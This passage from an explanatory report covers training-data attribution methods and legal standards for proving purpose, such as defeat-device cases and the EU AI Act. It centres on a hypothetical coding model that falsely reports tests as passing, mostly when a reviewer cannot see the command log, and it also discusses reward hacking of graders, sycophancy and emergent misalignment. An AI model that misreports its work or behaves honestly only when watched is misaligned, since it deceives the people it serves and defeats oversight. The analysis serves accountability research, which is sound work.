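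TracIn, which Pruthi and three co-authors published in 2020, avoids the Hessian. At each saved checkpoint, it compares the gradient of an example's loss with the gradient of the loss on the output in question. If the two point in similar directions, a training step on the example also made that output more likely. The score is

score = sum over checkpoints of (step size × gradient for the example · gradient for the output).

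A training example with a large gradient can score high even when that gradient barely aligns with the output's. Suppose the output's gradient has length 1. An example whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the output's (a cosine of 1 means the same direction) contributes 0.8 per unit of step size. An example whose gradient has length 20 and a cosine of only 0.05 contributes 1.0, so it ranks higher. Some methods therefore divide by the gradients' lengths and compare only their directions.

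Correcting for gradient size can create new problems. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) estimated how 200 fine-tuning examples affected a small model's refusals. Dividing by gradient size reversed the order they expected between refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so they omitted that step. An expert who reports only one version of a ranking may therefore not show, or even know, how much the ranking depends on whether this correction was applied.

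Full gradients are too big to store for every example. TRAK (2023) and LESS (2024) use random projections, which shrink each gradient to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. TRAK also averages over several models, and LESS accounts for how Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts its step sizes.

A newer approach compares activations, the model's internal activity as it processes text. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) represents each preference pair as the average activation on the chosen answer minus the average activation on the rejected one. It represents the unwanted habit as the activation on a response that shows the habit minus the activation on one that does not. It then ranks the pairs by how closely their direction matches the habit's.

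| Method | What the archive must contain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual retraining | Starting checkpoint, all data for the stage, code and settings, any graders | A training run for each version and seed |
| Influence functions | Trained model and the text of the examples | A gradient for each example and an approximate inverse Hessian |
| Gradient similarity over checkpoints | Several checkpoints, step sizes and the text of the examples | A gradient for each example at each checkpoint |
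| Projected gradients | A model and the text of the examples; some versions need several checkpoints | About $320 for 378,341 pairs, with LESS |
| Comparison of activations | Starting checkpoint, the pairs, and responses with and without the habit | About $30 for the same pairs |

The dollar figures are Xiao and Aranguri's estimates for renting data-centre chips at $2.50 an hour. Having a language model read and rate every pair would have cost about $500. The figures cover only the ranking, not the retraining used to check it.

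### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri tested their method on a behavior that nobody had deliberately trained into OLMo 2. The 7-billion-parameter version refused harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers found it without looking for it, when they grouped a sample of user prompts and preference pairs by the similarity of their activation differences.

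After preference training, the model complied 7.63% of the time on 120 test prompts, with 100 answers to each. The checkpoint from before that stage almost never complied. The researchers then ranked all 378,341 pairs, changed the top-ranked ones, and repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint.

| Pairs changed | Top-ranked removed | Random removed | Top-ranked switched | Random switched |
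|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 6.78% | 6.38% | 7.68% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 8.18% | 6.33% | 5.16% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 6.67% | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the dataset, cut harmful compliance by 63%. Switching their labels cut it by 78%, but the larger drop isn't stronger evidence, because switching 30,000 random pairs also cut compliance by 35%, and at 12,000 pairs random switching worked better than switching the top-ranked ones. Switching thousands of labels probably weakens preference training in general and leaves the model closer to the earlier checkpoint. After random switching, the model's score on a math test fell from 72.5 to 68.5 and it refused more safe requests. Both changes moved it toward that checkpoint's results.

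The removal result is more reliable, because removing 30,000 random pairs left compliance at 6.67%. The fall to 2.86% is also well outside the variation between runs. The three random removals gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%, a wider spread than the published margins of about half a point would suggest, because those margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for chance in retraining. A difference of one point between two methods could therefore easily be luck.

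The best method depended on how much data the researchers removed. When they removed 3,000 pairs, projected gradients lowered compliance to 3.75% and a language model's ratings lowered it to 3.48%, both better than comparing activations. When they removed 30,000, projected gradients did worst of the three, at 5.78%. The ratings still lowered compliance to 3.61%, so a person checking the data for toxic winning answers would have found much of the cause.

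That was possible because the responsible pairs were visible. In most of the top-ranked pairs, a user made a harmful request, the chosen answer complied and the rejected answer refused. The sycophancy in OLMo 3 had no such visible source, and filtering with the same method failed there. Xiao and Aranguri tested one habit in one family of models, and they note that nobody has tried the method on supervised fine-tuning or on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their result is good evidence that attribution can work on a preference dataset with plainly bad labels, but weaker evidence that it can work in other cases.

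They also traced the pairs to the 20 models that had written the answers. Removing every pair that came from the four models most over-represented among the suspect pairs cut compliance to between 1.17% and 3.28%, depending on the ranking. For a tribunal, the finding that these four models wrote the answers that taught the habit may be more useful than a list of 30,000 pairs, because it gives the developer a specific decision to explain.

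### A planted habit in reinforcement learning

Researchers need a habit with a known cause to measure how often attribution is wrong. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted one in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model on ten examples that taught it to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT", then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. During the first 200 steps of GRPO, a program gave a large bonus to some of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should pick out the rollouts that received the bonus. Nautiyal released the setup as BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for evaluating attribution methods.

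Retraining in a closely similar earlier setup confirmed that the bonus mattered. Leaving out the boosted rollouts reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while leaving out the same number of random rollouts changed nothing. (These runs came before some of Nautiyal's checks on the integrity of the experiment.)

The estimates that needed less computation did much worse. Each method could flag as many rollouts as had actually received the bonus, and the table gives the share it flagged correctly.

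| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TRAK-style method | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Ranking by gradient size alone, shown in the fourth row, uses no information about the habit, yet it matched or beat all the targeted methods on two of the three seeds. Without that row, a tribunal might think the targeted methods had found the cause at more than four times the rate of chance.

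The reason is that GRPO changes the model only through groups with unequal rewards, so a training step has a large gradient when it contains many such groups. The bonus made the rewards unequal. Ranking steps by gradient size therefore finds those in which training changed the model most, regardless of what it was teaching. Among the early steps that did change the model, every method performed about as well as chance. They could hardly have done better, because Nautiyal had recorded only one gradient for all 16 rollouts in each step.

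Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each output at one checkpoint. By then, 82% to 93% of the outputs contained "QZXBT", so an output without it was unusual for the model. The probability the model assigned to each output identified those with the word at least as well as any gradient method did. If nearly all the model's reports on skipped tests are false, the bank's expert could similarly mistake a method that only detects typical outputs for one that detects false ones.

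After a correction for this effect, the results varied from run to run. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks an output with the word above one from the same group without the word, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

An expert who had run only seed 1 would have concluded that direction identifies the outputs and size doesn't, while an expert who had run only seed 0 would have concluded the opposite. With the model from seed 1 unchanged, a new set of outputs lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. The habit also varied under identical settings, appearing in 100%, 40% and 70% of the final tests.

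On all three seeds, the gradient for the word "QZXBT" alone pointed in roughly the same direction as a target built from places where the model had actually used the word. It did not match a target built by inserting the word at the start of a reply, and on one seed that target pointed the other way. An expert in the bank's case should therefore build her target from false reports in real sessions, including the work that preceded them, rather than from the sentence "all tests pass" alone.

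These results come from one independent researcher who studied a nonsense word in a very small model, and a habit of false reporting may behave differently. The logs also stored hashes, short fingerprints that can confirm a text's identity but can't reproduce it, so Nautiyal had to generate new outputs for the later tests instead of examining the ones that had trained the model. The study also didn't test the comparison of activations. Still, showing that a method can fail takes less evidence than showing that it works, and three seeds are enough to suggest that a ranking from one run is unreliable.

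### Documents that resemble a habit

Attribution is harder still for pretraining, where retraining costs the most and developers often keep the data secret. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studies models that misbehave in many areas after fine-tuning on bad material from a narrow one, such as subtly harmful medical advice. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often label. The bad advice strengthened features associated with deception, manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Artificially strengthening a single feature made one model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, so some of these features clearly affect behaviour.

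Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 such features. They found many stories about villains, domination and coercive control. These stories would not prove where the model learned to misbehave, even if a lawyer could make a vivid exhibit out of them. The models' real pretraining data is not public, so the search used a stand-in collection. Strong activation also means only that a document resembles whatever the feature responds to. The researchers say they did not establish that the documents helped create the features.

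Their attempt to produce the misbehaviour from the documents had mixed results. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of the human-written text produced misaligned answers less than 5% of the time, often with much incoherent output. When a language model turned the same material into questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4% in one model, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. Both the subject matter and the question-and-answer format contributed. The experiment also used fine-tuning. The researchers could not afford to test the original claim by adding the documents to pretraining or leaving them out.

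### Why a contributing example need not show purpose

Suppose the bank's expert proves that the 2,000 examples raised the rate of false reports from 12% to 30%. The bank still has to prove that training favoured false reports because they misled a judge. If the examples came from honest programmers, removing them would reduce false reports just as much, even though none of the examples had misled anyone.

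The OLMo 2 pairs raise the same difficulty in a real dataset. GPT-4o scored the answers against a set of criteria, and in the suspect pairs it scored compliance above refusal. That was a mistake, but the answers complied openly with harmful requests, and the grader may have rewarded them for following the formatting instruction. The retraining shows that the pairs contributed to the habit, but nothing in it suggests that the compliant answers scored higher by deceiving the grader. The difference between contributing to a habit and deceiving a grader is even clearer in BehaviorTrace, because the bonus went to a meaningless word, and no judge could have held a false belief about it.

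An investigator who wants evidence of purpose should therefore vary the information the grader receives, as well as the training examples. She could retrain the coding model once with a grader that receives the command log and once with a grader that receives an irrelevant log of the same length. Suppose the rate of false reports falls from 30% to 10% with the real log but only to 29% with the irrelevant one. If the grader still reads the model's message, the original grader's lack of information about the skipped tests explains most of the false reports.

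Attribution can reduce this work by narrowing her search. She could rank the stored rollouts, rescore the highest-ranked false reports with the command log, and retrain only for the cases where the log changes the score. A weak ranking would waste some of her effort but would not decide the case. A failure to find influential examples would not clear the developer either, because the habit may have a diffuse source, like the sycophancy in OLMo 3.

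### Attribution as expert evidence

If the bank sued in a US federal court, a judge would first decide whether the jury could hear the expert at all. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party that calls her to show that, more likely than not, her specialised knowledge will help, her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, her methods are reliable, and she has applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges a flexible list of things to consider:

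- **Testing.** Researchers can test attribution by retraining, and Xiao and Aranguri did so for preference pairs. Success there says little about reinforcement learning, so the expert needs a test on the kind of training at issue.
- **Error rate.** No general figure exists. In BehaviorTrace, about 60% of the rollouts that the targeted methods flagged had not received the bonus, but nobody knows whether that figure carries over to larger models or real habits.
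- **Peer review and publication.** Much of the relevant work is very recent. Xiao and Aranguri's paper, for example, is a preprint from April 2026. Public code and data help, because an opposing expert can repeat the analysis.
- **General acceptance.** Gradient methods are standard research tools, but as Nautiyal points out, researchers have validated them mostly in supervised settings. Acceptance there does not settle which method suits a reward log, or whether to divide by gradient size.

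In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. There is such a gap between a ranking of training examples and the conclusion that a habit's purpose was to deceive. A judge might well admit an expert's opinion, backed by controlled retraining, that certain training pairs contributed to the habit, but exclude the same expert's opinion about its purpose.

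Proposed Rule 707, as published for comment in August 2025, would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. It would have limited effect on this expert's testimony. When an expert testifies, Rule 702 already covers her use of AI, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) noted in its May report. In attribution research, experts often use a language model to judge the outputs. Rule 707 would apply if the bank submitted an auditing program's list of suspect examples with no expert to explain it.

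After more than 70 written comments, the committee decided in May 2026 to recommend no action on the proposal for now. It rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, to require an expert in all but exceptional cases, and to require notice to the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panellists at a meeting in Boston on October 15 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software. An attribution program would be hard to classify in this way because it may do little more than compare lists of numbers.

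The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that some critics fear the rule would favour parties who can afford technical experts. Attribution already favours those parties without a new rule. A ranking may cost $30, but the retraining that makes it credible costs far more, and the bank would first need the developer's data. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has instead proposed that parties disclose the AI systems, training methods and prompts behind AI-generated evidence, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

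Whatever the rules, a court can ask whether the expert has run these checks, several of which come from Nautiyal's own checklist:

1. Did she retrain without the suspect examples, and also without an equal number of random ones?
2. Did she repeat the analysis with several seeds and, for reinforcement learning, several sets of outputs, and report every result?
3. Did her ranking beat simple ones that ignore the habit, such as gradient size and how probable each output was?
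4. Could her method have separated guilty examples from innocent ones at all, and has it found a planted cause in the same kind of training?
5. Did she use the original training text, and build her target from the disputed behaviour in its real context?
6. Did the change to the data damage the model's other abilities, which might explain the drop in the habit?
7. For the examples she blames, what could the judge see, and did the score change when the judge could see more?

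The first six questions concern whether the examples contributed to the false reports, and only the last concerns whether they were rewarded because they misled someone. An expert who cannot answer that one can still help the bank, but she should not use the word "purpose" in her testimony.

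## How courts and regulators prove what a product was designed to do

Courts often decide what a product was designed to do without a confession from its designer, inferring the purpose from the product's settings, tests, engineers' documents, and how well the maker's explanation fits that evidence. The diesel emissions cases are the closest comparison with the bank's case, because a car with a "defeat device" also performs better for whoever checks it than for everyone else.

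### Cars that recognise the test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage human health. Before a manufacturer could sell a type of car in the European Union, the car had to pass an emissions test in a laboratory. Regulation 715/2007 also banned defeat devices, with narrow exceptions. It defines a defeat device as any element of design that

1. senses temperature, speed or any other parameter,
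2. does so "for the purpose of" changing how any part of the emission controls operates, and
3. reduces the effectiveness of those controls in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use.

The definition requires a purpose, but lawyers disagree about which one. On a wide reading, software meets this requirement if it senses something in order to adjust the emission controls, as most engine software does. On a narrow reading, the software must be designed to make the controls work better when the car is being tested.

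Volkswagen's software met the definition on either reading. According to a judgment published by the legal database BAILII, it detected when a car was being tested and ran the engine in "Mode 1". On the road the engine ran in "Mode 2", and its NOx emissions exceeded the limits. Mode 1 returned more exhaust gas to the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature and so reduces NOx. In *The VW NOx Emissions Group Litigation* (Waksman, 2020), the English High Court held that this was a defeat device, and it had little to infer about purpose because software that detects a laboratory test has to be written deliberately.

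The EU Court of Justice considered software of this kind in case C-693/18, which came from France. According to Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021), the court held that a device which improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device even if the same improvement occasionally occurs in normal driving. It also held that a manufacturer can't justify such a device by saying that it keeps the engine from ageing or clogging up. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model reported honestly to auditors but misled most customers couldn't defend it by pointing to the few who got honest reports.

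The Court of Justice of the European Union's later *Judgment of the Court in Case C-873/19* (2022) holds that software is a prohibited defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective at normal temperatures during most of the year, so an accuser can prove the case without showing that the car recognised a test.

### How an English court inferred purpose from settings

The English diesel litigation involves about 1.6 million claims against many manufacturers. A trial that began in October 2025 examined about 40 alleged devices in sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Nobody alleged that any of these devices was the same as Volkswagen's. The claimants mainly argued that the emission controls worked well in the test but less well outside it.

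In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, the judge, Cockerill (2026), read the words "for the purpose of" narrowly. She reasoned that they imply a specific aim, and that drafters who didn't care about aims would have written "activates". On the claimants' reading, a car would break the law even if it reduced exhaust gas recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment, at −10°C. The later EU rulings did not bind her after Brexit, and she thought the EU court had decided them with much less engineering evidence than she had.

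Her reading covers "boundary devices" as well as software that detects the test exactly, because a manufacturer could easily evade a rule limited to exact detection by setting slightly wider limits. The hallmarks of a boundary device are settings that lie close to the test conditions and the lack of a good reason for them to start there.

One Mercedes device kept the engine's coolant at 70°C for a limited time after a cold start. The software reduced exhaust recirculation once the engine passed 80°C, so keeping the engine cooler could be expected to lower NOx emissions. The device came on only when several conditions were met, two of which resembled those of the emissions test.

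| Condition | Official test | Mercedes device |
|---|---|---|
| Outside temperature | 20–30°C | 15–35°C |
| Duration | 1,180 seconds | 1,300–1,600 seconds, when the engine started at 20–30°C |

Mercedes replied that both ranges were wider than the test's, and that the device behaved the same way on the road under the same conditions. It had come on in one road test at 16–19°C. Cockerill accepted these facts but said the temperature range and the timer worked together, so in practice the device rarely operated outside the test. She still found no "smoking gun" in the settings and turned to the documents.

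When Mercedes was preparing to remove the device in late 2015, someone there wrote that the coolant would no longer stay at 70°C during the test. This suggested that the writer, at least, saw keeping it at that temperature as the device's purpose. Mercedes had told the German regulator that the device protected the engine. At trial, its expert relied on a 2019 presentation to argue that 70°C was a "sweet spot" for emissions. Cockerill found nothing from the time of the design to support this, and no record of why the engineers had chosen 15°C rather than 13°C or what the timer was for.

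She concluded that the device was prohibited, but stressed that this was "not a conclusion of intent to cheat the test". The engineers had quite likely tuned the car to the test with some other benefits in mind, and had gone too far. She also refused to hold it against the company that two Mercedes employees did not testify, because neither seemed likely to know about the device.

The claimants proved this purpose but could not prove the device's effect. To measure emissions with the device off, engineers had to run the engine at 3,200 revolutions per minute for five seconds, which produced extra NOx. The device also seems to have come back on for about two minutes later in the test. Emissions exceeded the limit by 6.4%, which was within the normal variation between tests. If the case had depended on whether the device made the controls less effective on the road, the claim about the device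 would have failed. Purpose can therefore be easier to prove than effect, especially when an experiment to isolate the effect changes something else as well. An investigator who retrains a model without certain examples has the same difficulty.

The other prohibited device, in some Peugeot-Citroën cars, split the main injection of fuel in two. Constable (2026) recounts in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* that Cockerill found its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot. It was prohibited despite this legitimate main purpose. The conditions under which it ran coincided with the motorway phase of the test, and in a road test it ran for only one second.

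Cockerill also recorded that, on the claimants' reading, they would have proved three of the six alleged devices in Peugeot-Citroën's sample cars, four of eight in Renault's and four of eight in Nissan's. Leigh Day, a law firm for the claimants, objects that she departed from established EU case law, and the claimants intend to appeal. In August 2026, Constable let the damages trial against Mercedes, due to begin on 26 October, go ahead but suspended it for the other lead manufacturers.

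### From engine settings to trained behaviour

Cockerill's method suggests an experiment on the bank's coding model. Its false reports may also occur only under certain conditions, perhaps those in which a reader can't catch them. An investigator could add different sentences to the prompt and count false reports in the sessions where the model skipped the tests. The figures are invented.

| Sentence added to the prompt | False reports |
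|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| "Reports must be accurate." | 27% |
| "A reviewer will read your report but not the command log." | 31% |
| "A reviewer will read your report and the command log." | 3% |

The reminder about accuracy and the mention of a reviewer barely affect how often the false reports occur. The reports nearly disappear only when the reviewer could discover them. This pattern would be hard to explain if the false reports were a borrowed phrase or a slip in a long session. As with the Mercedes timer, the match is too close to be a coincidence.

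However, the match proves less about what people intended than it did at Mercedes. Someone at Mercedes set the temperatures and the timer, so a court could infer that person's aims from the settings. A model can become sensitive to being checked without anyone choosing that, if false reports earned points in training when the grader lacked the log and earned none when the grader had it. The match is then evidence of what training selected for, and a court would be inferring too much if it treated the match as evidence of the developer's intention.

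Missing documents also mean something different for an AI system. Engineers normally discuss an engine's settings, so the lack of any record explaining the timer counted against Mercedes. If a habit emerged from training without anyone knowing, nobody would have written a memo about it, so the lack of one is weak evidence against a developer. Missing records about the grader are more suspicious, because somebody decided what the grader could read.

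It is unclear whether a selected function would satisfy a rule worded like the emissions regulation. The High Court's official summary of its judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), says that a defeat device "objectively operates with the purpose" of improving emission control under test. It adds that there must be an intention to make the controls operate differently. The bank could argue that a history of selection supplies an objective purpose, and the developer could answer that someone must have had the intention.

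More recent EU law on vehicle emissions partly avoids this argument. Regulation 2024/1257 bans "manipulation devices" and defines them, in part, as any element of design that "results in" a car breaking the rules on the road while appearing to comply in the test. Cockerill saw this as support for her reading of the older law, but on its face the wording requires only a result, whatever the designer's aim. A rule for AI could likewise prohibit models whose reports are honest under evaluation and false in use, whatever the reason. Such a rule would need a standard for ordinary use. The older emissions law lacked one, as everyone at the English trial agreed that the test's emission limits did not apply on the road.

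### Trivago and the ranking that misled without a proven aim

In *ACCC v Trivago*, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices. Trivago promised in television advertisements to help people find the best price for a room. For each hotel, the site displayed one offer more prominently than the others. The ACCC argued that consumers would assume the prominent offer was the cheapest or had some other advantage, when the ranking depended heavily on how much each booking site paid Trivago per click.

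Australian law prohibits conduct that misleads or is likely to mislead, whether or not the company meant it to. The regulator therefore had to prove what impression Trivago's site gave and that the impression was false. Computer scientists examined the ranking algorithm for the court, assessed how much each input mattered, and found that the booking site's payment to Trivago was very important. Trivago's own data also showed that the top offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. The Federal Court found against Trivago in January 2020, an appeal failed later that year, and in 2022 the court ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million.

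In AI training, an expert can determine which features of a report raise its score, just as the experts determined what raised an offer in the ranking. Under a rule like Australia's, the bank might not need that evidence, because it could instead prove that the report was false and that a reasonable evaluator would believe it. The dispute would then be about whether the model's statement counted as the developer's conduct.

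The ACCC did not have to prove a deceptive purpose to win, and the same evidence would be much weaker if it had. The algorithm favoured offers that paid Trivago more, and an offer can pay more without anyone being misled. Trivago earned money only when people clicked, and people may have clicked on the top offer because they thought it was the cheapest. But to show that the ranking favoured expensive offers *because* they misled people, an expert would have had to compare clicks on the same offers with and without a clear label such as "ranked partly by payment". If the label had made no difference to the clicks, the misleading impression would have been a by-product of ranking by payment.

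### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

Courts sometimes have to decide what a party knew when it acted through a computer. In *Quoine v B2C2*, programs traded on both sides of a sale. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017, a fault cut off the price data that its own trading program relied on, and most offers disappeared from the exchange. The exchange's software then forced some customers to buy the cryptocurrency ether at whatever price was still on offer. The remaining offers came from B2C2, an electronic trading firm whose program had fallen back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

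Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so in 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal examined the state of mind of the programmer who had set the fallback price. It asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept the price, and whether he had acted to take advantage of this. The court rejected Quoine's defence after considering the program itself and the programmer's explanation that the price protected the firm when market data ran short.

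The majority's approach depended on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input and did only what the programmer had told it to do. The trial judge left open how the law should treat systems that could be said to have a mind of their own. Lord Mance, who dissented on appeal, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

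The majority's question has no clear answer for a trained model, because nobody wrote an instruction to report tests that had not run. The person who wrote the grader may have known that it couldn't see the command log, but that isn't the same as knowing that the model would lie to it. If the court considered only what that person knew on the day they finished the grader, it would usually find that they didn't know the model would lie.

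But the court held that the relevant period runs from the programming until the parties form the contract. In the bank's case, this would include anything the developer learned while training and testing the model, up to the sale. An audit of the reward log during that period could give the developer knowledge that the person who wrote the grader never had.

### Internal documents in the social media trials

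Internal documents can show when a company acquired such knowledge, so they were central to the social media addiction litigation that reached trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. Young users accuse the owners of several platforms of harming them through features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. They focus on design because a US statute, Section 230, largely shields the companies from liability for what other people post.

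The central claim is negligence. A plaintiff has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this was a substantial cause of the harm, but not that the company wanted anyone to become addicted. An internal study can help prove negligence even if it contains no plan to cause harm. In a slide from 2019, which leaked two years later, researchers at the company now called Meta wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The slide suggests that the company had reason to look for safer designs, though it doesn't prove that anyone designed Instagram to have this effect.

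In California, knowledge of a danger can also expose a company to punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. A jury can award them if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, so a company that knowingly disregarded a danger can be punished for harm it did not intend.

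Reward audits and reports from evaluators could play the same role in a case about a trained model, and might be better evidence than a study of users. Researchers studying users have to separate the effect of a platform from everything else in a teenager's life, whereas a developer can rescore a stored output with the log attached and see what the grader missed. But engineers decided to build the endless feed and could describe what it did, while an engineer writing an email about a reward might discuss only test scores and might have no idea which habits those scores were creating.

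### The EU's ban on manipulative and deceptive AI

The EU AI Act combines a rule about purpose with a rule about effects. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited anyone from marketing or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if the following conditions are also met:

- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
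- They lead people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The bank could probably show that its evaluator would not have approved the repair if she had known that no tests had run. It would have more trouble proving significant harm if it found the fault before any customer lost money. The word "purposefully" is the other obstacle because it applies to the technique, even though the phrase "or the effect" means that the bank need not show that anyone wanted to distort her decision. The Act's preamble states that a provider need not intend significant harm, which leaves open whether it must intend the manipulation.

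Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025), a technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or if it objectively aims to. This test suits trained models because, under the guidelines, a system can deploy such techniques without its provider having intended it. The guidelines' examples include a system that learned manipulation from training data containing many instances of it, and one that learned to game human feedback during reinforcement learning. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on flawed human judgement come close to the second example.

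The guidelines exclude manipulation that is merely incidental, provided that the developer has taken appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate it. They give no test for telling a technique that "objectively aims" to manipulate from an incidental one, but the distinction between selection for and selection of a property could provide one. If false reports scored higher because they misled the grader, the technique has an objective aim in a fairly clear sense, whereas if they scored higher because they were short, the misleading was incidental. Even then, the developer would have to show what it had done about the problem, so an accuser who can't prove selection for misleading could still win by showing that the developer did nothing.

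The guidelines are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. Its diesel judgments suggest that it would be willing to read a purpose requirement broadly to protect the public. But a breach of Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer would argue, as the car manufacturers did in England, that companies must be able to know in advance what a rule with such penalties forbids.

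### When a developer keeps a reward that favours misleading outputs

Unlike the people who write a defeat device, the people who set a training reward may not know what habit they are creating, and the result can surprise them as much as it surprises the customer. An accuser might reply that the developer can no longer plead ignorance once it discovers what the reward favours, and that if it then keeps the reward, it has adopted the habit as its own.

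Suppose the developer introduces a grader in March that reads only the final message. In June, one of its analysts audits the reward log and finds that false reports of passing tests score 0.41 higher than honest ones on the same tasks. She also finds that the gap disappears when the grader receives the command log. The developer keeps the grader, trains the model for another two months and sells it to the bank in September.

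From June onward, the developer is in much the same position as an engineer who knows what a device does and leaves it in the car. Its decision to keep the grader has a date, and perhaps minutes and a signature. Under a rule based on knowledge, as in *Quoine*, what the developer knew before the sale could be enough. The developer would also struggle to call the false reports incidental under the Commission's guidelines, because it took no measures against them. In California, the audit would be evidence of conscious disregard.

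A developer can know about an effect without aiming at it. The test that Ward and colleagues propose for an agent's intentions also works for a company. Suppose the developer kept the old grader because reading every command log would have doubled the cost of grading. It would have been just as happy with an honest model at the same cost, so the false reports were a side effect that it foresaw and tolerated, like the loss of Alice's car. Now suppose instead that the developer tried the better grader, found that it cost no more and produced equally good repairs, and dropped it because customers approved fewer of the honest reports. Then the developer wanted the approvals that the false reports brought, and it needed the customers' false beliefs to get them.

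Some areas of law distinguish less sharply between foreseeing a result and aiming at it. In English criminal law, a jury may find that a defendant intended a result if it was a virtually certain consequence of the act and the defendant knew this. With a 30% rate of false reports, some customers are virtually certain to be misled, although no particular customer is. A tribunal that borrowed this rule could find intention from the June audit alone. It would also treat nearly every large developer as intending some errors, because any model with a known error rate will mislead someone. The rule would make more sense if it applied only to errors that the developer knew its training rewarded and could have stopped rewarding at reasonable cost.

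What the developer knew matters too. If the audit had reported only that false reports scored higher on average, the developer might reasonably have thought that those reports accompanied better code. Only the comparison with the command log showed that the grader was being misled. The tribunal would also have to decide whose knowledge counts. If the analyst never shared her finding, the people who renewed the grader did not knowingly keep a faulty reward, though the company may have been careless in how it handled the audit.

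The argument also depends on when the developer learned of the habit, because knowledge gained in June can't explain what training selected in April. If the habit was fully formed by June and the last two months of training did nothing to maintain it, the developer's decision to keep the grader did not cause the false report. The accuser would then have to rely on the decision to sell a model with a known habit. A quick response also helps the developer. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to keep the flattery.

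The developer's knowledge doesn't change anything inside the model. Two companies could train identical models with identical graders when only one company had read an audit showing that the grader rewarded false reports. Training would have selected the false reports for the same function in both models, and whatever the models aimed at would also be the same. Keeping a reward after learning that it favors false reports can therefore establish the knowledge missing from a case against the developer, and is sometimes good evidence of the developer's purpose. It is not evidence that the model meant to deceive.

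A rule that depends on actual knowledge also gives developers a reason not to audit their rewards. Legislators can reduce this incentive by asking what a developer ought to have known, so that ignorance is no defence if an ordinary audit would have found the problem. They also have to decide whether a repair can be used as evidence against the developer. Cockerill took Mercedes's removal of its device as a tacit acknowledgement that the device was hard to defend. In US federal courts, Rule 407 generally prevents an accuser from using a repair made after the harm to prove negligence or a defective design, so that companies aren't discouraged from making repairs. If the developer replaced its grader only after the false report had harmed the bank, the bank could not use the replacement to prove fault, but it could still use the June audit.

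## How tribunals prove the purpose of a state's conduct

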